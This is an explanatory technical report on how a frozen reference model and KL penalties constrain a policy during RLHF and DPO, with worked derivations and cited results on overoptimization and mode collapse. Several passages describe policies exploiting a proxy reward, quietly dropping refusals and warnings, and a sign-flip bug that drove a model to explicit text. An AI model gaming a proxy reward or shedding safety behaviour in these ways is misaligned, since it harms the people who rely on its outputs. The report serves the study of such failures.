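# What a frozen reference model preserves as the trained policy drifts away

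## What a frozen reference model is and what it is used for

A frozen reference model is a copy of a language model that developers set aside at the start of a training run and leave unchanged. Training updates another copy, called the policy. Developers use the frozen copy to penalize the policy for departing from it, to provide a baseline for measuring what the policy has learned, or to judge the policy's answers. They usually do this because the score the policy learns to raise captures only part of what they want. They hope the frozen copy will supply the rest, namely the fluency, knowledge and habits that the model already had.

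The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model the actions are tokens, the words and word fragments in which it reads and writes. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is then a product, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, write it:

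$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. A four-token response whose tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 has probability 0.072 and a log-probability of −2.63 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A model can score a finished text this way without writing anything, because one pass over the text gives the probability of each token.

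Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then continues with the same objective on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the policy writes responses, something scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The scorer is often a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained theirs on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. The reward model's output is a proxy reward, the score that training optimizes in place of the quality the designers care about.

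The reference model is usually a snapshot of the policy taken after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*). The policy and the reference therefore start out identical. Any later difference between them is drift, which can occur in their probabilities, internal representations or behaviour, and these do not necessarily change together.

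### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The standard measure of drift in probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two models' probabilities. It has two directions, and they differ in which model writes the text over which one averages. Reverse KL samples from the policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

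Forward KL samples from the reference model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Reverse KL and forward KL are both zero when the two distributions agree, but they can differ greatly when the distributions don't. Suppose a reference model answers a medical question directly 90% of the time and advises seeing a doctor the other 10%. If training cuts the second kind of answer to 0.1%, reverse KL is 0.10 nats and forward KL is 0.37. If the advice disappears altogether, reverse KL rises only to 0.105, while forward KL becomes infinite. Suppose instead that half of the policy's answers are of a new kind that the reference model would write once in a million times. Reverse KL is then about 6.2 nats.

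Most training recipes that penalize drift use reverse KL because it can be estimated from text the policy is already generating. As the example shows, this penalty is large when the policy adds new behaviour and small when it drops old behaviour, so a model can stop giving the cautions or refusals it occasionally gave with very little penalty.

Sources use the names "forward" and "reverse" KL inconsistently. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "reverse" for the divergence that samples from the policy, and this report does the same. Mao and colleagues call the same formula the forward KL. Readers can identify the divergence by the order of the two distributions in the formula.

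### Three uses of the frozen copy

The oldest use is the KL penalty. Training subtracts from each response's reward a charge proportional to how much likelier the policy finds that response than the reference model does. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the modified reward as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

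where beta sets the strength of the penalty. They used a beta of 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, with the reward scaled to a standard deviation of one on the reference model's own outputs. A news summary whose log-probability under the policy is 10 nats above its log-probability under the reference model thus loses a full standard deviation of reward. A Reddit summary with the same gap loses less than a third of one. The policy that maximizes this objective has an exact formula, the reference distribution reweighted toward high reward.

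Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the frozen copy as a baseline. It trains on a fixed set of response pairs, each with one response marked as preferred, and needs no reward model or fresh samples. For each response, DPO computes how much the policy has changed its log-probability relative to the frozen copy. Training widens the gap between this change for the preferred response and for the rejected one. The loss depends only on these changes, whatever the responses' original probabilities were.

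The third use of the frozen copy is as a judge. A developer puts the policy's output in a new prompt, asks the frozen model to evaluate it, and converts the reply into a reward. Besta and colleagues classify this as direct reinforcement learning from AI feedback because it doesn't use a separate reward model. A typical judging prompt, such as the one in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), presents a conversation and two candidate replies, gives the principle for comparing them, and asks for a single letter, A or B. The judge may be an unrelated model or an earlier version of the policy, and it is frozen if its weights stay fixed during training.

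### How likely a text is, and what the model says about it

The KL penalty and DPO both depend on how likely the frozen copy finds a text. A judge's reward depends on what the copy says about the text. Both numbers can come from the same weights, which makes it easy to treat them as two readings of one opinion. They are probabilities of different things:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{"A"} \mid \text{judging instructions}, x, y_A, y_B)$$

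The left-hand quantity is the probability that the model would write $y$ in reply to $x$. The right-hand quantity, which has no mathematical relation to the first, is the probability that the model would write the letter A after reading instructions, a question and two answers.

A popular misconception can be very likely text because the training data is full of it, yet the same model may well call it false when asked. A correct answer in Latin to an English question is unlikely text, but a judge could still mark it as correct. Likelihood is a poor guide to quality when good responses are rare or oddly phrased. A verdict is unreliable when the judge lacks the knowledge to check a claim, or when something in the response, such as a confident tone or an invented citation, sways it. How often likelihood and verdict disagree in a given model has to be measured, but a developer should not take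 a small KL divergence as evidence that the frozen copy would approve of the policy's answers if prompted to grade them, or a run of good grades as evidence that the policy has stayed close to the frozen copy.

### The fixed reference and the policy that wrote the batch

Most reinforcement learning code also uses a model that is easy to confuse with the reference. It is usually called the old policy, and it is the version of the policy that generated the current batch of responses. Because generating responses is slow, trainers commonly make several updates from each batch. Each update moves the policy further from the old policy, which makes the batch a worse guide. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and its descendant Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) address this problem by clipping. They compute the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability under the old policy,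 and they remove the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around one.

The GRPO objective in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses both the old policy and the fixed reference. It takes a clipped ratio to the old policy and subtracts a weighted KL term toward the reference. In the pseudocode in *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026), the last step of every loop overwrites the old policy with the current one, while the reference is never overwritten.

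Clipping therefore limits the size of each step but not the total change. Suppose the upper clipping limit is 1.2 and each batch raises some token's probability by the full 20%. After twenty batches, the token is about 38 times as likely as at the start, even though no single batch has exceeded the limit. (Even the per-batch limit is soft, since Mao and colleagues point out that clipping removes an incentive but puts no hard bound on the resulting update.) Measuring the accumulated change requires a comparison with a fixed reference.

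The term "trust region" is also used inconsistently. In reinforcement learning it normally means a limit on one update, as in Trust Region Policy Optimization, an older method that keeps each new policy near the previous one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses it for the penalty toward the fixed reference. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two functions, although one model sometimes serves both in the algorithms it studies. The distinction matters in practice because several 2026 training recipes, as Lambert reports in *Lecture 10*, dropped the penalty toward the starting model but kept a limit on drift from the sampling policy. Knowing that a model was trained with "KL regularization" or a "trust region" therefore reveals little about what was preserved unless one also knows which model it was compared with.

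### Where the practice came from

Frozen reference models were first used in neural sequence generation to produce music. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a recurrent network to predict the next note of a melody, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory. The rules captured only a fraction of what makes a tune good, and a network trained on them alone could have forgotten the rest. *Sequence Tutor* therefore kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalized KL divergence from it. Earlier algorithms in the same family had penalized divergence from the previous iteration's policy, whereas the fixed copy tied the network to what it had learned from data. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to chatbots and explained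 the two terms of the log-ratio. The reference model's term rewards realistic word choices, and the policy's own term rewards variety, which matters because dialogue models tend to repeat a few stock replies.

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty when training the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model, on rewards learned from human choices. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages variety, keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and forms part of the task definition. Their labelers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a mock sentiment task produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference and gave the first two reasons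 again.

Neither list includes values. Expectations have since grown. Huang and colleagues describe KL regularization as a common way to stabilize training and help preserve existing behaviour. In a modern assistant, that behaviour includes honesty, refusals and much else that its developers worked to instil.

### Values and surface behaviour

To test how much a frozen reference model can hold in place, we need testable definitions of values and surface behaviour. Values here are stable dispositions to favour some outcomes or stances across new topics, framings and situations. Surface behaviour is wording, format, style and habitual openings on familiar prompts. If a customer-service model still opens with the same courteous sentence but now steers people toward the more expensive product, its values have changed while its surface behaviour has not.

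The frozen copy is a distribution over text, not a list of values, so a value affects the penalty only by making some texts more probable than others. That influence can be small, as an accident at OpenAI in 2019 showed. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward and also changed the sign of the KL penalty. The net effect was that training favored the worst-rated text while still keeping the model close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, fluently, even when the prompt was innocent.

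Some arithmetic makes the result less surprising. If a policy produces only a subset of the reference model's outputs and keeps their relative probabilities, the reverse KL is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the reference model assigns to that subset. In their ordinary sentiment runs, the same researchers targeted a divergence of 10 nats, which is enough to discard all but one part in 22,000 of the reference distribution. In a reference model trained on novels, many kinds of unpleasant text have about that share of the probability.

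The penalty also doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Suppose a reference model answers "safe" 40% of the time and "unsafe" 60% when asked about a product's safety, and the policy moves to 99% "safe". That change contributes about 0.86 nats, while a harmless shift in style that averages 0.1 nats per token contributes 10 nats over a hundred-token answer.

The penalty for drifting from the reference model can still protect a value well where that model strongly favours one behaviour. If the reference model would comply with some dangerous request only once in a million attempts, a policy that always complies diverges from it by about 13.8 nats on that prompt, and with a large enough beta no plausible reward would outweigh the penalty. There is hardly any protection where the reference model was about equally likely to behave either way. Training also computes the penalty only on its own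 prompts, whereas a value, as defined above, has to show on prompts outside the training run.

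## Setting up a KL penalty toward the reference model

A developer who adds a KL penalty has to choose a checkpoint to freeze, a value of beta, a place for the penalty in the training code and a direction of KL. The formula for the policy that perfectly optimizes the penalized reward is relevant to all of these choices, because it shows what the penalty can preserve in the best case.

### The optimal policy

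For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus beta times the reverse KL:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Writing out the KL divergence and moving −β outside the brackets gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y) - \log\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)\right]$$

The products $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not add up to one across responses. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution:

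$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the penalized objective. Any other policy scores lower by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out. Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference".

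Suppose someone asks a chatbot why a laptop is slow. The reference model gives a generic tip 70% of the time, a specific fix 29% of the time and a full diagnosis 1% of the time, and the reward model scores these replies 0, 1 and 3. At a beta of 1, the weights before normalization are 0.70, 0.29e ≈ 0.79 and 0.01e³ ≈ 0.20. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.69, gives the optimal probabilities.

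| | Generic tip | Specific fix | Full diagnosis | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 3 | |
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Optimum, beta 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Optimum, beta 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.2 |
| Optimum, beta 0.1 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | almost 1 | 4.6 |

The reference probability multiplies everything else in the formula, so a reply with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. This rarely rules out a reply in practice, because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability.

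A rare reply, however, can become the usual one. Halving beta from 1 to 0.5 makes the full diagnosis about five times as likely. The formula doesn't account for whether the reply deserves its reward of 3, so the probability of an invented diagnosis that the reward model wrongly scored 3 would rise just as much.

The KL penalty is very good at preserving the reference model's habits when they don't affect the reward, but can be quite bad at preserving habits that lower the reward slightly. In the optimal policy, replies with equal rewards keep their relative odds at every beta above zero, because the same exponential factor multiplies each of them. Suppose the reward depends only on whether a repair works, and the reference model includes a warning to back up files in 80% of its working answers. In the optimal policy, that share stays at 80%. But if the reward model scores answers with the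 warning just 0.1 lower, perhaps because they are longer, then at a beta of 0.05 the odds of a warning fall by a factor of 7.4, and only 35% of working answers include one.

This analysis assumes perfect optimization on each prompt separately. A real policy uses the same weights for every prompt and trains for a limited number of updates, so it can lose behaviors that the formula would preserve.

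### Which checkpoint to freeze

According to Lambert, developers usually freeze the fine-tuned model as the reference, but sometimes they freeze a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. Developers who skip fine-tuning can freeze the pretrained model.

The choice of reference model can matter more than beta. For example, a pretrained model might refuse a harmful request 5% of the time, its fine-tuned version 95%, and a checkpoint from earlier safety training 99.9%. Suppose a new reward model measures only helpfulness and scores compliance one point above refusal. At a beta of 0.5, the optimal policy's odds of complying are 7.4 times those of the reference model, whichever checkpoint the developer freezes. The optimal policy therefore complies 99% of the time with the pretrained reference, 28% with the fine-tuned one and 0.7% with the safety-trained one.

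A later checkpoint doesn't protect everything better, though. The penalty can only pull the policy toward the frozen model's behavior, and fine-tuning may already have weakened abilities from pretraining. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, got worse at some public language benchmarks. As Lambert describes, its developers responded by adding a term to the objective that rewarded the policy for assigning high probability to pretraining documents. That term covers text that might never come up with the reinforcement-learning prompts.

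Freezing an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint also carries forward the reward from that stage. If the earlier stage reached its optimum with reward $r_1$ and strength $\beta_1$, the optimum of the new stage is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r_1(y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2(y)}{\beta_2}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model from the earlier stage. The mistakes of the earlier reward model persist along with whatever it taught correctly.

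A checkpoint can also make a poor reference if its output distribution is too narrow. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied this in policies with continuous actions, fixing the reference policy's average behaviour at 60% of optimal performance and shrinking the variance around it. As the variance approached zero, the KL terms and gradients exploded and training became unstable. Language models choose among discrete tokens, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but a checkpoint that almost always gives the same reply will produce very large log-ratios for any other reply.

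### How large to make beta

Beta is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference model. Its effect depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling both beta and every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A developer who copies a beta from someone else's recipe therefore has to copy the reward scaling too.

The formula also gives the beta at which one response overtakes another. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive it by setting the two optimal probabilities equal:

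$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}$$

In the laptop example, the full diagnosis becomes more likely than the specific fix when beta falls below 2/log 29, or about 0.59. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the equation on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs. Two of its good outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, so the predicted crossover was at a beta of about 0.13. The trained policy's preference did switch between beta values of 0.15 and 0.10.

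A developer can use this equation to estimate whether training will make a new behaviour dominant, given roughly how much better the behaviour scores and how rare it is in the reference model. The estimate works equally well for unwanted behaviours that the developer has anticipated.

Too large a beta stops the policy from learning. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries. When the reverse-KL strength was above 0.02, the model did no better than one trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty, so they used 0.01.

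Instead of fixing beta, a developer can fix the amount of drift. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019 with a feedback controller, which Lambert writes as

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t (1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

If the measured KL is 50% above the target, the error term hits its limit of 0.2 and beta grows by 2% per update, doubling after about 35 updates. Runs with different random seeds end up with about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare. According to Lambert, most developers who still use a penalty have gone back to small fixed betas.

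### What the penalty did to overoptimization

The classic measurements of how drift relates to quality come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized policies against the smaller models.

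The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. The curves were simple functions of $d$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the fit was

$$R_{\mathrm{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

and for best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, it was

$$R_{\mathrm{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\, d)$$

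Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants unrelated to beta. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at about 1.8 when the divergence is 20 nats, and the gain is gone by 148 nats. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, so their gold reward began to fall at a larger divergence. Policy size mattered little, with a 6-billion-parameter policy peaking at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion.

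Gao and colleagues ran nearly all of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they did vary its strength, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Penalized runs settled at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalized run early.

The closed-form optimum predicts the higher proxy reward. No policy within the same KL distance of the reference model has a higher proxy reward than $\pi^*$, so a penalized policy learns to get as much proxy reward as possible from each nat of drift, which doesn't help if the proxy is wrong. On this evidence, beta determines where on the curve training stops but does not raise the curve.

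Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend heavily on their hyperparameters, and it comes from one synthetic set-up with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. Gold reward is also a single number, so two policies with the same score could have retained quite different behaviors.

A KL limit that is safe for one training method isn't necessarily safe for another. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling to achieve a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either reward, while a well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

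### In the reward or in the loss

Some code adds the KL penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, instead of subtracting it from each response's reward. Open Instruct, an open-source training library, does this with a fixed beta of 0.05, according to Lambert.

The two implementations look interchangeable, but they can push the policy in different directions. The correct gradient of the reverse KL is

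$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward produces the KL penalty's gradient, because policy-gradient methods multiply $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ by the reward. If a programmer instead puts the sampled log-ratio into the loss and differentiates it, the reference model's term disappears because it doesn't depend on the weights being trained. This leaves only $\nabla \log \pi(y)$, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The penalty then only adds noise, even though the logged KL value looks sensible.

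GRPO code commonly uses another estimate, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi - 1 - \log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi)$. Its average over the policy's samples is the reverse KL, but the average of its gradient is $-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\nabla \log \pi(y)]$, which is the gradient of the forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues, citing earlier work by Tang and Munos, say that GRPO may have ended up estimating the forward KL by accident. So the name of the penalty in a configuration file is not enough to tell a developer which kind of drift it discourages. (How well these estimates measure drift is a separate problem from their gradients.)

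### Forward or reverse KL

With a forward-KL penalty, the optimal policy belongs to a different family. When some response with the maximum reward has positive probability under the reference model, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the maximum reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds here too.

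For the laptop question, the forward-KL optimum at a beta of 1 gives the generic tip a probability of 0.23, the specific fix 0.14 and the full diagnosis 0.62. The forward penalty allows a much bigger shift toward the rare full diagnosis than the reverse penalty, which limited its probability to 0.12. But the forward penalty better preserves low-reward replies. At a beta of 0.1, it leaves the generic tip with a probability of 2.3%, whereas the reverse penalty leaves it with less than one chance in a hundred billion.

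A forward-KL penalty does little to prevent new behaviour. If a response with a reference probability of zero has a higher reward than anything the reference model can write, the optimal policy under forward KL may give it substantial probability. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) illustrates this by comparing a bell-shaped reference distribution with a policy that had drifted slightly and had also moved 5% of its probability to a new peak six standard deviations away. Adding the peak raised the forward KL from 0.043 to only 0.094 nats, but raised the reverse KL from 0.043 to 0.745. Moving the peak further away increased the reverse KL but left the forward KL almost unchanged.

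Reverse KL is better for discouraging strange new ways of earning reward, while forward KL is better for preserving occasional refusals or alternative solutions. The two penalties can be used together, but each has its own beta to tune.

### Why the answers become less varied

Policies often lose variety during reinforcement learning. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, they settle on one good answer when many exist. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because if the reference model gives every answer a positive probability, the optimal policy does too. This guarantee holds, but it is very weak. At a beta of 0.1, all three laptop replies have positive probability, yet a user could ask the question a million times and probably see only the full diagnosis.

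GX-Chen and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that lack of diversity is often the correct solution to the penalized objective. When beta is small, a tiny difference in reward can make one response far more probable than another. At a beta of 0.001, a response that scores 0.1 higher than one equally likely under the reference model becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely. If two responses have equal rewards, their relative odds stay the same as under the reference model, so a correct answer that was rare among correct answers remains rare. Neither lowering beta nor switching to forward KL changes this.

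In one test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was asked for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded equally for both answers. With the ordinary reverse-KL penalty, at betas from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. According to the formula, equal rewards should have preserved the base model's odds between 1 and 2, but any run that settled on 2 reversed them. Limited sampling and imperfect optimization must have caused some of this collapse, and the penalty was too weak to correct it.

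*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing average reward. It argues that a KL penalty only counteracts the pressure toward collapse, and needs careful tuning to do so. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that the penalty no longer has to counteract collapse and can be used to preserve the reference model's behaviour.

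The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, changes the rewards of good answers. It picks a high-scoring answer $z$ that the reference model finds likely, and gives every other answer $y$ above a quality threshold the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right)$$

The added term cancels the reference model's preferences among good answers, so the optimal policy gives them all equal probability. In many runs, the Qwen model then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. But some of the reference model's preferences may be worth keeping. If the reward model scores answers equally with or without a safety warning, this method removes the reference model's tendency to include the warning. *SAGE* (2026) also reshapes the reference distribution, using a guide function. It improved both single-attempt and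 multiple-attempt accuracy on mathematics problems.

Li and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL and recommend forward KL. They measured variety with Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Before training, they had the reference model attempt each problem eight times. They applied a forward-KL penalty only on problems it had mastered (at least six correct answers out of eight for the Llama model), using correct responses saved from the reference model. Because the responses were saved in advance, the reference model didn't have to run during training.

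The results below are for the Llama model after training on Bird, a set of database-query problems. Spider is a different set of query problems, and the last column averages Pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Bird, single answer (%) | Bird, Pass@16 (%) | Spider, Pass@16 (%) | Mathematics, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
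| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Forward KL on mastered problems | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL performed almost equally well, and neither restored Pass@16 to its original level. On unfamiliar tasks, the forward-KL model kept its mathematical ability, while the reverse-KL model did worse than the model with no penalty.

These declines have to come from imperfect optimization, or from training on some problems changing the policy's behaviour on others that the penalty doesn't cover. The closed-form optimum can't explain them. When correct answers earn 1 and incorrect answers earn 0, the optimal policy is at least as likely as the reference model to answer each training problem correctly, so its Pass@k on those problems can't be lower.

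The table also can't show how much of the improvement comes from the direction of KL, because the forward-KL method rehearsed answers already known to be correct and limited the penalty to mastered problems. Li and colleagues also tested divergences between reverse and forward KL. Even the setting closest to reverse KL scored 57.90 on mathematics, far above the ordinary reverse-KL penalty, which suggests that much of the benefit came from rehearsal and the choice of problems. On Spider, Pass@16 rose steadily from 80.1 to 83.6 as the divergence moved toward forward KL, so direction probably matters too.

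Other research seems to favour reverse KL. Lambert describes work in which reinforcement learning, a form of reverse-KL minimization, forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, a form of forward-KL minimization. Fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL from new training data, which pulls the policy toward the new examples. Li and colleagues' penalty instead samples from the old model and pulls the policy back toward it. *Beyond Mode Collapse* recommends approximating forward KL toward a third distribution, a target built from groups of sampled answers. Claims that forward KL preserves more or less than reverse KL are hard to use without knowing which distribution supplies the text.

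The rehearsal method is awkward to use for preserving values. Li and colleagues could check automatically whether a query returned the right result, and they kept only the responses that passed. To rehearse honesty or refusals, a developer would need prompts that bring out those behaviours and a way to decide which of the reference model's responses to keep.

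## Using the reference model as the baseline in direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which is derived from the same objective as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but never measures the KL divergence during training. For each pair of responses, the reference model provides one number, the log-probability it assigns to the preferred response minus the log-probability it assigns to the rejected one. The loss depends on how far the policy's own difference exceeds that number.

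### From the penalized optimum to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the optimal policy for a penalized reward, which is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Taking the logarithm and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This recovers the reward from its optimal policy, apart from the term containing $Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible response to the prompt.

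DPO avoids the sum by assuming that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the probability that someone prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on $\delta$, the reward of $y_w$ minus the reward of $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta}} = \sigma(\delta)$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. DPO then puts the current policy in place of the unknown optimal one and maximizes the probability of the choices in the dataset. If $u(y)$ is the policy's log-probability for response $y$ minus the reference model's, the loss is

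$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\, u(y_w) - \beta\, u(y_l)\right)\right]$$

Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid is the implicit reward of a response. Grouping the same terms by model instead of by response gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)\right]$$

where $\Delta_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ is the policy's margin and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference margin, is the same difference under the reference model.

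Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a business plan is sound, and labelers prefer a candid answer to a flattering one. If the reference model is about 20 times as likely to write the flattering answer, the reference margin is −3 nats. The policy starts with the same margin, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69, as it does for every other pair. At a beta of 1, moving the policy's margin to −1 cuts the loss to 0.13. A pair whose margin went from +3 to +5 has the same loss, even though the policy ranks that pair correctly and still ranks the business-plan pair wrongly.

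Reference margins don't change during training, so a developer can compute them once and store them. Even without this shortcut, DPO keeps only two models in memory, while the classic reinforcement-learning pipeline keeps four, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

Beta still determines how far the data can pull the policy from the reference model. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the ideal result for a pair on which a fraction $\alpha$ of raters prefer $y_w$. In terms of margins, it is

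$$\Delta^* = \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If three quarters of raters prefer the candid answer, the ideal margin is about −1.9 at a beta of 1 and +8 at a beta of 0.1.

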